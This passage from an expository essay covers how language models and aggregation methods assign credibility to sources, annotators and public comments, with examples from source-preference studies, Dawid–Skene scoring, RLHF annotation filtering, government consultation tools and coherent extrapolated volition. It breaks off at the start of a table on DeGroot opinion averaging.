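### Measuring how far one source moves the answer

The *Source Preference Index* expresses a source's influence as a single number. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, adapted it from research on how people take advice:

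index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus).

The focal value is the figure given by the source under study, the consensus is the average of the other sources' figures, and the estimate is the model's answer. An index of 0 means the model ignored the source under study, and 1 means it adopted that source's figure.

In one trial, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49%, while the other three sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 52 to 55%. An answer of 55% gives an index of (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.82, and an answer of 52% gives about 0.91. Averaging all four sources would have given 73.75%, for an index of 0.25.

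The formula can also be rearranged:

estimate = index × focal value + (1 − index) × consensus.

The index is therefore the focal source's credibility weight, inferred from the output of a system that doesn't report one. It is undefined when the focal source agrees with the consensus, and it measures how much influence the source had, not how much it deserved.

The analyst deserved less trust because his margin of error was too narrow. He reported a range of 48.97 to 49.03%, but a survey of 2,400 customers, the sample size in the experiment, would have a range about four points wide. The six models in the study identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when they saw this kind of claim alone and were asked to review the statistics. In the group conversation, they questioned it far less often, and they frequently endorsed the analyst even when they did. Sonnet called the margin suspicious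 just before giving its answer.

Across the study, a claim with no method behind it had almost no influence when the other sources disagreed. Describing a plausible method gave a source considerable influence, and adding statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Warnings in the prompt didn't solve the problem. A checklist of the exact errors to look for cut Sonnet's index by 0.45 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.30 for valid ones.

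*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of evidence can matter more than its amount. A list of 64 coin tosses and a count of the same tosses are equally good evidence, but nine models treated the list as worth 20 to 53 tosses and the count as worth 9 to 151.

These results concern style and don't directly address race or gender, but they could still matter for fairness because learning to write like an analyst takes schooling and practice. A Flint resident who wrote that the water smelled of sewage would have been making a bare claim.

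### Recognizing reliability without using it

Sonnet's remark about the margin is an example of a wider gap between what a model can identify and what affects its answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured that gap for sources' track records. In their test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been correct in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model, in separate requests, which source had the better record and which answer it would choose. They then swapped the two records, changed nothing else, and asked again.

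In the odds calculation used earlier for the five witnesses, a source that is right seven times in eight multiplies the odds by 7, and one that is right half the time leaves them unchanged. A hearer who relied only on these records would side with the better source every time. Swapping the records would reverse every choice, a shift of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Correctly names the source with the better record | Shift in choices after the swap |
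|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All five models could say who had the better record, but in their choices they ranged from ignoring it to following it every time. Changes to the prompt can narrow this gap between knowing the record and using it. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in the prompt, the shift for the older Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 25.6. When they also organized the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them, it reached 64.4. The same changes had almost no effect on a smaller Qwen model.

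Asking an aggregator's model which sources it finds credible is a poor way to check whose testimony influences its output. Schuster and colleagues compared the preferences that 13 models stated with the preferences their choices showed, using 15 pairs of source types. In 38 of the 195 cases, the two were significantly opposed.

### Scientists, spiritual leaders and a river spirit

The weight a source gets also depends on the subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, compared six models with people who had judged vague New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the scientist more credible, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models mostly favored the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements as equally meaningless ones in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader's ratings fell and most of the models switched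 to favoring the scientist.

Guan also invented a village with two men who forecast the level of the river. One was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each then explained village events, attributing a recurring fever, for example, to conditions in the goat pens or to spirits of the burial ground. When the better forecaster endorsed an explanation, five of the six models gave it 18 to 30 points more credence if it was natural, but less than 6 points more if it was spiritual. The models gave spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with, which could be part of the reason. But the gap remained in four of the five when Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits.

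The better forecaster lost credibility if he said a river spirit told him the levels. His advantage on natural explanations was about 5 to 18 points smaller than in a version where he read the levels off a marked post, although his record was the same. In the spirit version, GPT-5 gave his account of the goat pens slightly less credence than that of the man who was right half the time.

Guan varied roles, methods and track records, so this is not direct evidence of identity prejudice either. It comes closer than the experiments with news sites, because crediting a spirit is much more common in some communities than in others. A hearer might fairly conclude that this forecaster understands causes less well than his record suggests, but it is harder to justify ranking him below someone whose forecasts were no better than a coin toss.

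Guan suggests two possible reasons why models separate the spiritual from the scientific. They may have learned to do so from text, where spiritual vocabulary usually appears with spiritual speakers and technical vocabulary with scientists, or from the later training that teaches assistants to be respectful about faith and careful about evidence. Comparing a model before and after that training would help distinguish these explanations. The same comparison would be useful for the urn experiment, where models gave no weight to a reporter described as Black and Arnold and colleagues attributed this to later training.

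## Why scoring people by agreement can penalize those who are right

Some aggregators calculate a reliability score for each contributor and weight that person's answers by it, rather than leaving credibility to habits a language model picked up from text. This is straightforward if someone already knows the right answers, as a teacher grading an exam does. When nobody does, aggregators usually score people by how closely they agree with one another.

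### The Dawid–Skene loop

The best-known way of doing this began with medical records. Two observers may record the same patient's answer differently, and often nobody can find out which of them was right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. A simplified version works as a loop:

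1. Take the most common answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Score each person by how often their answers match the guess.
3. Guess again, this time giving more weight to people with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips, used this loop to decide whether the people in them looked bored, confused, engaged or frustrated. The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. It also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which helps if an observer often misses an illness but rarely reports one that isn't there.

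The weight in step 3 is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right. Someone who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The fraction is the factor used earlier for the five witnesses. Taking its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the aggregator can add up the weights of the people who gave each answer and pick the answer with the larger total. A person who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Below 50% the weight is negative, because a "yes" from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for "no".

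*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that these weights are the best possible if the aggregator knows each person's true accuracy and people err independently, which the earlier odds calculation also assumed. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the accuracies, so it doesn't need to know them in advance. But it still assumes independent errors, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the method's key assumption.

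The method can work well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on 12 simulated *annotators*, or data labelers, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, it recovered 94.4% of the correct labels, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote. In simulations for *STABLEVAL* (2026), the method had the lowest error of those compared, even when up to 40% of the annotators were adversarial.

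### Seven people with the same blind spot

Suppose ten residents answer ten yes/no questions about a bus route, four of which concern the service after 10 p.m. Seven never travel that late. They answer those four from the printed timetable, which is out of date, so all seven get them wrong. The other three residents work night shifts and get all ten questions right.

On every question, the majority answer is whatever the seven said, so they match it ten times out of ten, while the night workers match it six times out of ten. A score of 100% would give infinite weight, so suppose the system caps scores at 99%.

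| | Each of the seven | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 100% |
| Score against the majority answer | 99% | 60% |
| Weight the system assigns | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight their true accuracy would earn, with the same cap | 0.4 | 4.6 |

The system gives more weight to the less accurate group. In a simple vote on the late buses, the night workers would have lost 7 to 3. With the new weights they lose 32.2 to 1.2, so their share of the total falls from 30% to less than 4%. If the weights had reflected true accuracy, they would have won 13.8 to 2.8.

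Repeating the loop changes nothing, because the reweighted answers are the same as the first guesses and each person gets the same score as before. The loop therefore settles almost immediately, which an engineer would normally take as a sign of success. Adding more questions would not help if four in ten still fell in the blind spot, and neither would adding more residents in the same proportions.

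The loop would also settle if it started from the night workers' answers. They would then score 99% and the seven 60%, and the loop would choose the correct answers every round. But the method favors the wrong solution because it treats people's errors as independent. The seven share one error because they all read the same timetable. If errors were independent, seven people who are each 60% accurate would all miss the same question only about once in 600 times (0.4 to the seventh power), while three such people would do so about once in 16 times. On that assumption, the three seem far more likely to be mistaken.

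Had the seven been just as inaccurate but made their mistakes separately, the method would have served the night workers well. The majority of all ten would be right about 94% of the time, if a coin toss settled ties. The night workers would then score 94% and the others about 63%. Scoring by agreement goes wrong here because the errors are shared. (Some statistical methods can recover a correct minority answer, but they need other information or assumptions.)

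### How much do real errors overlap?

The clearest measurements come from panels of AI models, which developers often use in place of human graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

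effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. For the seven residents, whose errors coincide completely, *r* is 1 and the formula gives a single vote.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, where fewer than one such pair would be expected if the models had judged independently. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the pairs right, slightly fewer than a simple majority vote, which got 72.0%. People also shared errors, though less than the models did. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes. These figures treat the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so they don't count errors that most of those people shared.

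*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to the bus example, since the answers to legal questions don't depend on a vote. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about one question in seven, the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

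### A prejudice that nobody put in

So far each person's score is based on their own answers. The seven have a credibility excess and the three have a credibility deficit, but nobody has judged anyone by their social group. On Fricker's account, this looks more like innocent error than testimonial injustice.

That changes if the system has to weigh the views of people it has no scores for. Suppose a city keeps agreement scores for thousands of residents and trains a model to predict a newcomer's score from their name and way of writing. If most night workers belong to one immigrant community, the model will predict best by giving low scores to people whose names are common in that community. This can happen even if nobody gives the model any information about immigrants and its training data contains no hostile sentences.

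Now a woman from that community reports a broken streetlight. Her neighbors have no blind spot about streetlights, and she may never have ridden a night bus. If the model predicts a score of 60% for her and 99% for a resident with a majority name, it would take twelve people with her score to outweigh one with his.

Her low weight rests on a generalization that is true of how often people with names like hers agree with the majority, but false of how often they are right. Simon, the employer in Maitra's example, at least relied on a generalization that was true of the job applicants around him. The generalization about her also resists counter-evidence in a perverse way, because the night workers' scores go down each time they correctly report something that the majority has missed.

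Gaps of this kind exist in real data, though they can be small. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that White annotators' agreement with the combined labels averaged 0.42, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Men and women did not differ significantly. Agreement varied far more within each racial group than between the groups, so a model trained on these scores would probably penalize Black annotators only slightly. The scores don't show whether annotators who agreed less were more often wrong.

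### What quality filters remove

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems to recognize abusive comments and to give better answers. To improve answers, developers typically have people compare pairs of them, then pool the comparisons to train a single model that scores new answers, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes. Before pooling the comparisons, a developer may drop some annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove someone for giving too many unexpected responses among the choices developers face. Technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none.

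Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers on language technology (*Who Annotates in NLP?*, 2026). For tasks from 2022 to 2025, papers reported filtering out some annotations or annotators in 23.9% of cases, settling disagreements by majority vote in 12.0%, and keeping the full spread of answers in only 0.6%, or 11 tasks. All three practices may be more common than these figures suggest, because papers often leave out such details. Some of the filters relied on attention checks rather than agreement.

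In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters based on people's answers correctly identify spammers, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. They found only two suitable datasets that still included known spammers. In one, 123 people had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site had answered questions about their experience of that work. The datasets' creators had marked 15% and 19% of the participants as spammers, respectively.

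The researchers tried three common filters, including MACE, a relative of the Dawid–Skene method. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. On the workers' survey, none classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of participants, the average answers drifted from those of the genuine participants.

Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can pass an agreement test if that answer is the most common one. A worker who thought about each question but had an unusual experience could score worse. Outvoting these workers is harder to justify than outvoting someone on whether a comment is offensive, because they were describing their own jobs.

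Majority labels can lose a group's judgments without removing anyone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the majority had labeled safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn that those groups object. (Text summaries can lose rare opinions too, even if nobody has scored the speakers.)

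Scoring by agreement can also determine which AI systems replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a model could stand in for people by comparing its judgments with theirs. In a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The paper recommends separate versions of the test for researchers who want each group represented.

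### Some dissenters are careless

There are good reasons to filter responses. People paid by the task sometimes click through without reading, and a system that trusted every dissenter would be easy to sabotage. The night workers could also have been wrong. If the timetable had been correct, the ten residents' answers would have produced the same scores, so no one can tell from the scores whether a dissenter is careless, mistaken or right.

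Telling careless annotators apart from sincere dissenters takes evidence other than agreement. One possibility is to check whether each person's own answers are consistent, since someone can disagree with everybody else and still be consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Careless or confused answers can therefore change many verdicts, though the reversals don't prove that the new verdicts were better. A consistency check would also miss a spammer who always answers "no".

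The time raters spend on each judgment is another clue to their reliability. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) had people judge research pitches, and excluded junior raters who averaged less than a minute on each. This raised the juniors' mean accuracy from 25.3% to 31.7%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rule would not penalize a slow, careful dissenter, but it might penalize a fast reader.

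Test questions with known answers are the most direct check, but someone has to write the *reference standard*, the trusted set of correct answers. If the bus company wrote it from its timetable, the night workers would fail. Using experts may not solve this. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying their shared biases.

### Keeping disagreement and assigning seats

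Another approach is to estimate a separate answer for each group of annotators and score people against their own group, as Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) do in *NUTMEG*. They tested the method on 150 simulated annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. As the groups disagreed on more items, the Dawid–Skene method, MACE and majority voting became worse at recovering the smaller group's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

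However, NUTMEG needs a lot of data when a group is small. When the smaller group made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on that group's answers. At 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15. With real annotators, it improved predictions of how polite people would find a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

In the bus example, a method like this would not rate the night workers as incompetent. But it would give the city two answers to each question about the late buses, and only one of them would be true.

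Jury learning lets a system's operator decide how much weight each group gets. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a comment for toxicity. The operator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system then draws many juries that fit this makeup, predicts each juror's rating and reports the verdict of the median jury.

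An ordinary classifier trained on the combined ratings also has an implicit jury that nobody chose. In this dataset, that jury was 74% White. On a scale from 0 to 4, the classifier's predictions differed from Asian annotators' ratings by an average of 0.83 and from Black annotators' by 1.12. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, the moderators included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the implicit jury had. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

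The main advantage is that anyone can see the weights and object to them. But the jurors are predictions, and the people they represent never see the new comment. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that predicting opinions by group can make a group look uniform, and says it is no substitute for collecting more people's views. The predictions may also be worst for the people who most need to be represented. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model designed to preserve disagreement and found that they still did better on annotators who tended to agree with others. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also found some disagreement that no possible grouping of annotators could explain.

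Assigning seats also doesn't determine who is right. If the city gave five seats to each group of residents, every question about the late buses would end in a tie. Gordon and colleagues allow the jury to change with the subject, so that more women judge comments about women, for example. The city could likewise give night workers most of the seats on questions about late buses, but it would first have to realize that these workers know more about the buses than the majority does.

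## What AI summaries of public opinion leave out

A city can invite residents to write comments about its late buses and have a language model summarize them all. Some comments influence the summary more than others, even though nobody calculates a credibility weight for each one.

### From a comment to a line in a summary

Suppose a night worker writes, "The 11:40 bus failed to come nine times in March. I kept a list." A model that summarizes 2,000 comments has to make four decisions about this one, though not necessarily in separate steps.

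| What the model settles | The claim keeps its force | The claim loses force |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to select it | The summary mentions missing buses | The summary covers only fares and routes |
| What to merge it with | Other reports of missing buses | All complaints about "reliability", including buses five minutes late |
| Whom to attribute it to | "Night workers who use the route" | "One resident" |
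| How to phrase it | "A resident who kept a list reports nine missing buses" | "Some residents feel the service is unreliable" |

Phrasing can do as much damage as omission. If a summary recasts a worker's report of nine missing buses as a feeling, an official has nothing to check against the bus company's records. A summarizer that hasn't seen the worker's list shouldn't present the missing buses as fact either, so "reports" is a fair word. The worker suffers a credibility deficit if the summary states the company's own figures as fact but describes the list as a feeling, when the evidence for both is equally good.

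### The DeliberationBank study

Selection is the easiest of the four to measure. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries cover individual people's opinions, using a new dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, 300 Americans answered in their own words. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that view. They also rated how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

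There were far too many pairs of opinions and summaries for people to rate, so the researchers trained a small language model to predict the ratings. This judge model takes one person's opinion and one summary and outputs scores between 0 and 1. The researchers used it to grade summaries by 18 models.

To study minority views, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good for the United States, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. They defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and counted those who said yes. Second, they used software that places texts with similar meanings close together, sorted the texts by stance or topic, and picked out those most isolated from their neighbors.

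| Group | Shortfall in representativeness, tariffs | Shortfall, AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose texts were unlike the others | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| People chosen at random, in the same proportion as the unusual texts | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so a gap of 0.08 is a little under two-thirds of a point. The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about that much. When the researchers applied the second definition to all ten questions, every model scored 0.031 to 0.040 lower on representing the unusual texts.

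The two definitions picked out mostly different people. On both questions, less than 10% of those who met either definition met both. One respondent felt out of step but had written, as many others had, that it was too early to judge the tariffs. Another held the rare view that tariffs would help restart conversations about race, but did not consider it unusual. The researchers suggest that models overlook the first kind of opinion because people express it hesitantly and the second because few people share it, but they did not test these explanations separately.

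The judge is the weakest part of the study. Its representativeness scores correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings, although general-purpose models did worse as judges. It might also score hesitant or unusual opinions lower regardless of what the summary contains. The random groups rule out group size as the cause of the gap, but not this possible bias.

When the researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. This result doesn't support the paper's introduction, which also lists order bias among the findings.

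### Minorities of opinion

The study defines minorities by opinion rather than social identity, so a white banker with an unusual theory about tariffs belongs to one, while a Black woman who agrees with most people does not. The researchers did not compare scores by race, gender or class, so the gap they found is not yet evidence of identity prejudice. Nor is it necessarily a credibility deficit, because every summary has to leave something out, and a preference that three people in 1,000 share may deserve little space.

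Rarity is a poor reason to leave out testimony. If only three of 1,000 respondents use wheelchairs, they may be the only ones who can report that the ramp at the station is too steep. A model that drops points because few people make them would drop this one. Miragoli calls a similar tendency epistemic conformism.

### Life stories and changed labels

A few studies come closer to testing for identity prejudice. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarize life-story interviews with 154 Black and white Americans. They used software to compare the summaries with the transcripts, and three psychology students read eight of the interviews and judged the summaries.

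The students found that the models often left out or played down painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and a woman's detailed account of being molested as a child went unmentioned. The researchers suspect that safety training may explain the second omission. When a Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, a model summarized this as "hatred for white people".

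The software also detected differences between groups, though many were small and they varied by model. One model's summaries differed most in meaning from the original stories when the storytellers were Black men. Summaries of white men's stories gained the most wording associated with competence, relative to the transcripts. The students found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees' stories, but more gender stereotypes in summaries of men's stories than of women's. They saw no consistent racial difference in how faithful the summaries were.

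Such comparisons can't fully separate a model's bias from real differences in people's lives and speech. Subbiah and colleagues therefore had the models summarize each interview again, this time with an added sentence stating the person's race and gender. All three models were then less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among Black men's core values. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. The interviews had not changed, so the added sentence must have made the difference. However, the researchers always stated the person's true identity, so they did not test how the models would summarize the same interview if given a different race or gender.

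Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, ran that test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 70 short texts about requests, such as for a loan or a visa, each with points for and against, and changed only the age, gender and background of the person concerned. After a model summarized a text, they masked the words that revealed identity and had the model decide from the summary whether to approve the request. Summaries slanted against a group would have lowered that group's chances of approval, but the chances hardly changed. The only significant difference concerned age, in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and Huijzer and Chen say it could be a false positive.

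The same models were clearly biased when they decided on the full texts, generally favoring women, younger people and people described as African-American. On ten requests in Dutch where GPT-4o's answer was not almost certain, it was 19 percentage points more likely to approve an African-American applicant than a European-American one.

So a model that discriminates when it makes decisions may still summarize fairly, at least when it summarizes one person's short text at a time. Huijzer and Chen used texts that averaged 120 words. They did not test how a model chooses whose views to include when it summarizes a consultation with thousands of people.

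### Tools that governments use

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Consult tool proposes a list of common themes, which officials edit. A language model then matches each response to the themes, and officials see how often each theme came up. According to the government's published record for Consult, this is only a first stage, and analysts should look further where the themes are ambiguous.

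The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of the tool by the team that built it, using a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers left the tool's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of responses. In a separate phase, two reviewers chose the same themes as each other for 65% of responses. In both phases, reviewers saw the tool's choices before making their own, which probably raised both figures.

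The team also checked for bias by disability. Reviewers changed the themes the tool assigned to 27.0% of responses from disabled people and 27.6% of those from other people. They marked about 4.4% of responses from each group as fitting none of the themes. This is good evidence that the matching was equally accurate for both groups, but the team did not report a similar check for race or gender. A response that fits only a very vague theme would also pass this check.

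The evaluation covers rare views less well. One test compared how the tool and the reviewers ranked themes by frequency, but excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question. On a question with 5,000 responses, a point made by 240 people would have been excluded. When reviewers corrected the tool, they added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so by their standard it mostly erred by missing things people had said.

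The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that lists rare points separately as "golden insights", because a point that only a few people make can still matter for policy. In a blind test, the tool found 124 (75%) of the 165 main themes that human analysts had identified in the same responses. The rate ranged from 57% to 85% across questions. In real consultations, officials edited the tool's list of themes after reading a random sample of responses, and the original list contained 90% of the final themes.

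The 90% is less impressive than it looks because the officials started from the tool's own list. A random sample is also a poor way to find rare points that the tool missed. Someone who reads 200 responses has about an 18% chance of finding a point that one in 1,000 respondents makes.

The department then tested whether the tool matched themes less accurately for some groups, using 3,612 responses and information on age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. It found no systematic disadvantage but acknowledged several limits to the test. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyze. Human analysts had supplied the themes, so the test could not show whether the tool overlooks some groups' concerns when it generates its own. The analysts might also have guessed who was writing and been biased themselves, in which case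 the test would count a tool that shared their bias as accurate.

Testing whether a tool can identify which side people are on reveals little about how it merges their arguments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock if they accept food assistance benefits. All four were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule, but one model sorted the arguments into 137 themes on average and another into 237. The deepest disagreements disappeared when the researchers supplied an expert's list of 17 categories, but the researchers concluded that the list had only hidden them. One person also labeled 40 of the comments, then revised the labels after seeing the models' versions. The revised labels often framed the comment in a way that none of the models had.

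Agencies would lose even more if they also had models write the comments. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written and human comments on proposed US regulations. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on experience. Procedural claims made up 60%, compared with 16% in the human comments.

### The Habermas Machine

People who respond to a consultation rarely get to correct the summary before officials use it. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, gives them that chance. Participants write down their opinions on a divisive question such as immigration. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much each participant would like them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the system then picks a statement by simulating an election among the participants. The participants criticize this statement, and the system revises it.

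Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives a figure of just over 56%, so the preference was modest.

The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them. The statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. But Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* that people's own support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

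Proportional weight suits votes better than testimony. If one person in a group of five has been through the asylum system, her account of how long it took should get more than a fifth of the weight. A system that searches for statements most people will endorse might also drop an account that makes the others uncomfortable, although the study did not test for this. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that two of the developers have acknowledged that the system could favor majority opinions.

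### Would people do better?

Human summarizers omit and distort too. Analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the transport department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. In very large consultations, some departments never analyze the rest, whereas the transport department's tool processes every response. Members of the public told the department they worried that AI would misunderstand poor English, but reasoned that human analysts might too. Sharoff similarly argues that institutions may disregard people who don't write in the expected style.

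In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that the alternatives to AI exclude people in other ways. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and town halls favor people with free time and confidence over shift workers and non-native speakers. The three authors want AI to synthesize opinions on a much larger scale, but concede that its summaries often underrepresent minority views.

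AI mostly does well in direct comparisons with people. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine to human mediators. On the questions the transport department could check, its tool's results generally matched those of human analysts at least as closely as the analysts' results matched one another.

None of these comparisons shows whether people or models are better at preserving rare views. The department looked for studies in which separate human teams listed themes from the same responses and found none, so it is unclear whether a second team would have found more than 75% of the first team's themes. The DeliberationBank researchers scored only summaries by models, so a civil servant's summary might have left a smaller or larger gap.

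Even if models omit no more than people do, their omissions may spread further. Separate teams of analysts will probably overlook somewhat different things, but a single tool could overlook the same kind of comment in hundreds of consultations a year. Departments that used it would see no discrepancy to investigate when they compared their results.

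## How unequal credibility shapes a simulated moral future

A consultation summary covers what people have already said. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would instead work out what people would come to want and act on that. It would therefore have to predict arguments that nobody has had yet, including who would win them.

### Growing up together

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

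The AI would imagine all of humanity knowing more, thinking faster and being closer to the people they wish they were. The last condition deals with motives that people disown. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The further a prediction gets from anything Fred could now understand, the less the AI should rely on it to make something happen. It should be more willing to follow a predicted "no" than a predicted "yes".

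Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to predict how people would interact, because people change one another's minds. He does not want it to predict who each person would become by making decisions alone "in a padded cell". He hopes that including these interactions will capture the social forces that make people kinder.

Simulating people's moral growth requires a model of who persuades whom. Suppose a man dismisses what women tell him about harassment at work. If the AI builds its simulation of him from his present habits, the simulated man will dismiss what simulated women tell him. He could go through fifty years of simulated moral growth and hardly be affected by what they said.

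Yudkowsky does not want programmers to set credibility weights by hand. When a reader asked whether a wise minority's vision might be the better goal, he replied that he strongly disliked weighting people by wisdom and kindness because it smacked of disenfranchisement. He would extrapolate everyone instead. But including everyone doesn't give them equal influence over one another. If the simulated conversations have persuaded one group to adopt another's opinion, the AI will count the first group's members in full, but as supporters of an opinion they did not start with.

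Yudkowsky's proposal leaves some room to prevent this. The AI may ignore social influences that people would not want it to extrapolate, and prejudice could be one of them. It is harder to say whether the AI could recognize prejudice.

### Two groups that average their opinions

A simple model of persuasion, proposed by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, shows how much unequal credibility can affect a group's opinions. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with an average of their own and other people's, weighted by trust.

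Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and everyone within a group agrees. If *s* is the trust A gives B and *t* is the trust B gives A, then each round works like this:

new A = (1 − *s*) × A + *s* × B

new B = *t* × A + (1 − *t*) × B

If each group gives the other half its trust, they meet in the middle after one round, and each supplies half of the consensus. Now suppose A cuts its trust in B to 0.1, while B still gives A 0.5. The groups still reach a consensus, but more slowly, and B's share of it is

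*s*/(*s* + *t*) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1/6.

The formula holds because one weighted average of the two opinions stays the same from round to round. If B's opinion has weight *w* in that average, then after a round B's original opinion has weight (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × (1 − *t*). This equals *w* only if *w* = *s*/(*s* + *t*). Because the average stays constant while the groups converge, it must equal the opinion they converge on.

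Suppose the groups rate how wrong a practice is, from 0 to 100. Group A starts at 20, and Group B, whose members suffer from the practice, starts at 80.

| Round | A, with equal trust | B, with equal trust | A, when it discounts B | B, when A discounts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
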